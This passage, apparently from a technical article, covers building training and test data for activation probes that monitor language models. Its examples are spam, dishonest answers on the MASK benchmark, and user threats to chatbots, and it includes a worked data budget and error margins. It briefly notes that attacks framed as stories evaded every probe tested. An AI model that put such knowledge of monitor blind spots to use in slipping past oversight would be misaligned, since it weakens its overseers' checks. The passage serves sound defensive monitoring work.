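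The stories were difficult for every probe in the table, and none had trained on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% when prompted to classify the requests, so part of the difficulty comes from the attacks themselves, and a larger set of ordinary attacks would probably not help much.

### Starting from a handful of real positives

For a very rare concept, researchers may have only a few real positive examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on 1 to 10 positives to detect spam emails and dishonest answers from the MASK benchmark. They used either the same number of negatives or many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK).

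The extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK. With 50 to 150 positives, they raised it by 0.000 on spam and 0.007 on MASK. When the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives made little consistent difference with few positives and slightly reduced performance with many.

A simple calculation shows why the benefit is limited. Suppose that both classes have variance σ² along some direction. The variance of the estimated difference of means along it is

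σ²/n₊ + σ²/n₋

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With 5 of each, this is 0.40σ². With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, it is 0.20σ², the same as with 10 of each. Even unlimited negatives are therefore worth no more than doubling a balanced dataset. The study used other kinds of probe, so this is only a rough guide, but it explains why the gain fades once there are enough positives to make the error small anyway.

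Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini to write more spam based on the real examples. Adding one model-written email per real one raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Growing the positive set to 10 or 20 times its original size lowered average performance, although probes built on sparse autoencoders kept improving.

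The researchers suggest that the probes began to learn the generator's style. Suppose this style adds a vector b to each model-written activation, and a share s of the positives are model-written. The average of the positives then shifts by s·b. When the set of positives is twice its original size, s is 0.5, and at 20 times it is 0.95. The negatives are all real, so their average doesn't shift. Having the same model write negatives too should cancel much of this shift, but the researchers didn't try it.

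### A plan for one concept

Suppose a company wants to detect users who threaten a real person in conversations with its chatbot, and about one conversation in 1,000 contains such a threat. These amounts are illustrative but a reasonable place to start.

| Data | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs written by people | 100 pairs | Define the concept |
| Generated conversations | 600 | Fit the probe |
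| Natural conversations for fitting | 50 threats, 1,000 others | Fit the probe, choose the layer and threshold |
| Untouched natural conversations | 200 threats, 5,000 others | Final test |

The company first lists the five kinds of threat it cares about: open statements, messages drafted for the victim, practical questions about an attack, threats inside long pasted texts, and threats that develop over several turns. People then write 20 pairs of texts for each kind. One pair could be "Tell Marek I'll be outside his flat with a bat" and the same sentence with "cake" instead of "bat". Other pairs should contrast a real threat with the same words in a novel or a police report. Writing these pairs forces the company to decide what counts as a threat before it pays for thousands of labels.

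**Generated conversations.** Three language models each write 40 conversations of every kind, half with a threat and half without. Every model writes both classes in every format, so neither authorship nor format predicts the label. When Checkervarty combined small datasets from four generators, the average AUROC rose from 0.838 to 0.939 for high-stakes situations but hardly changed for harmful replies. For instruction-following, the combined data did worse than one generator's data alone on four of six test sets. Because combining generators doesn't always help, the company should compare the combined set with each generator's set alone.

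It can use the first 200 conversations to measure T. If T is 0.80, the rule gives R = 1 + 2 × 4 × 0.20 = 2.6. With 11 examples per kind, the half-gain size is about 29, and if k is 1, reaching 90% of the improvement takes about 260 examples. A set of 600 would be enough even if the true number were twice that.

To find 250 threats, the company has to screen about 310,000 natural conversations. This assumes two language-model judges that each recognise 90% of threats, wrongly flag 5% of other conversations, and make independent mistakes. People would then read the roughly 1,020 conversations that both judges flagged. Around 770 would be false alarms, such as crime fiction, which are useful as difficult negatives. The company can include 250 of them in the 1,000 negatives used to fit the probe and keep the rest as a separate, difficult test set.

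Fifty naturally occurring examples of threats are enough to start with, since McKenzie and colleagues improved their probe with only 32 real examples. The synthetic data still helped when they had 256 real examples.

The conversations in the final test should come from different users and preferably a different product. The company fixes the direction, layer and threshold first, then runs the test once. It should also test a word-count classifier fitted to the same training data.

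If the probe finds 80% of the 200 threats, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. If it flags 1% of the 5,000 other conversations, the margin is about 0.3 points. At those rates, only about 7% of the conversations it flags in use would contain a threat, because threats are rare. The test also covers only threats that both judges recognised, so the company should add cases from user complaints or moderators' records and report those results separately.

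### When to depart from the plan

If the aim is to find a direction the model itself uses, more of the budget should go to pairs in many wordings, irrelevant contrasts as controls, and interventions. Collecting 600 conversations for broad coverage would be less useful. Noël's estimate of about nine wordings is a possible starting point, although it comes from comparing models on a single concept.

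For a common concept such as sentiment in reviews, natural examples are plentiful. Researchers can write a few pairs to define the concept and put their remaining effort into collecting reviews from more sources.

Ten real positives are too few to split between training and a final test. Even if all ten were in the test and the probe found eight, the margin of error on that 80% would be about 25 points. Researchers can instead fit the probe ten times, leaving out a different real positive each time, and add many real negatives and about one model-written positive per real positive. This would give only a rough estimate of how well the probe works on that source, which is not enough to justify relying on the probe alone.

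Privacy rules may prevent the company from keeping users' conversations. In that case, it could fit the probe to generated data and test it on conversations that users have volunteered, though users may rarely volunteer conversations that contain threats. If the company removes names from real conversations, it should also remove them from the generated ones, because otherwise the probe could learn to detect where names were removed.

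Collecting more data also helps little when the labels are in doubt. On one of Checkervarty's test sets for harmful replies, the average AUROC stayed at about 0.74 even with 590 training examples. When a language model checked the contested labels in that set, it rejected about a sixth, mostly because they described the user's request rather than the assistant's reply. If careful readers often disagree about whether a conversation contains a threat, the company should revise its definition and relabel a sample before it pays for more conversations.
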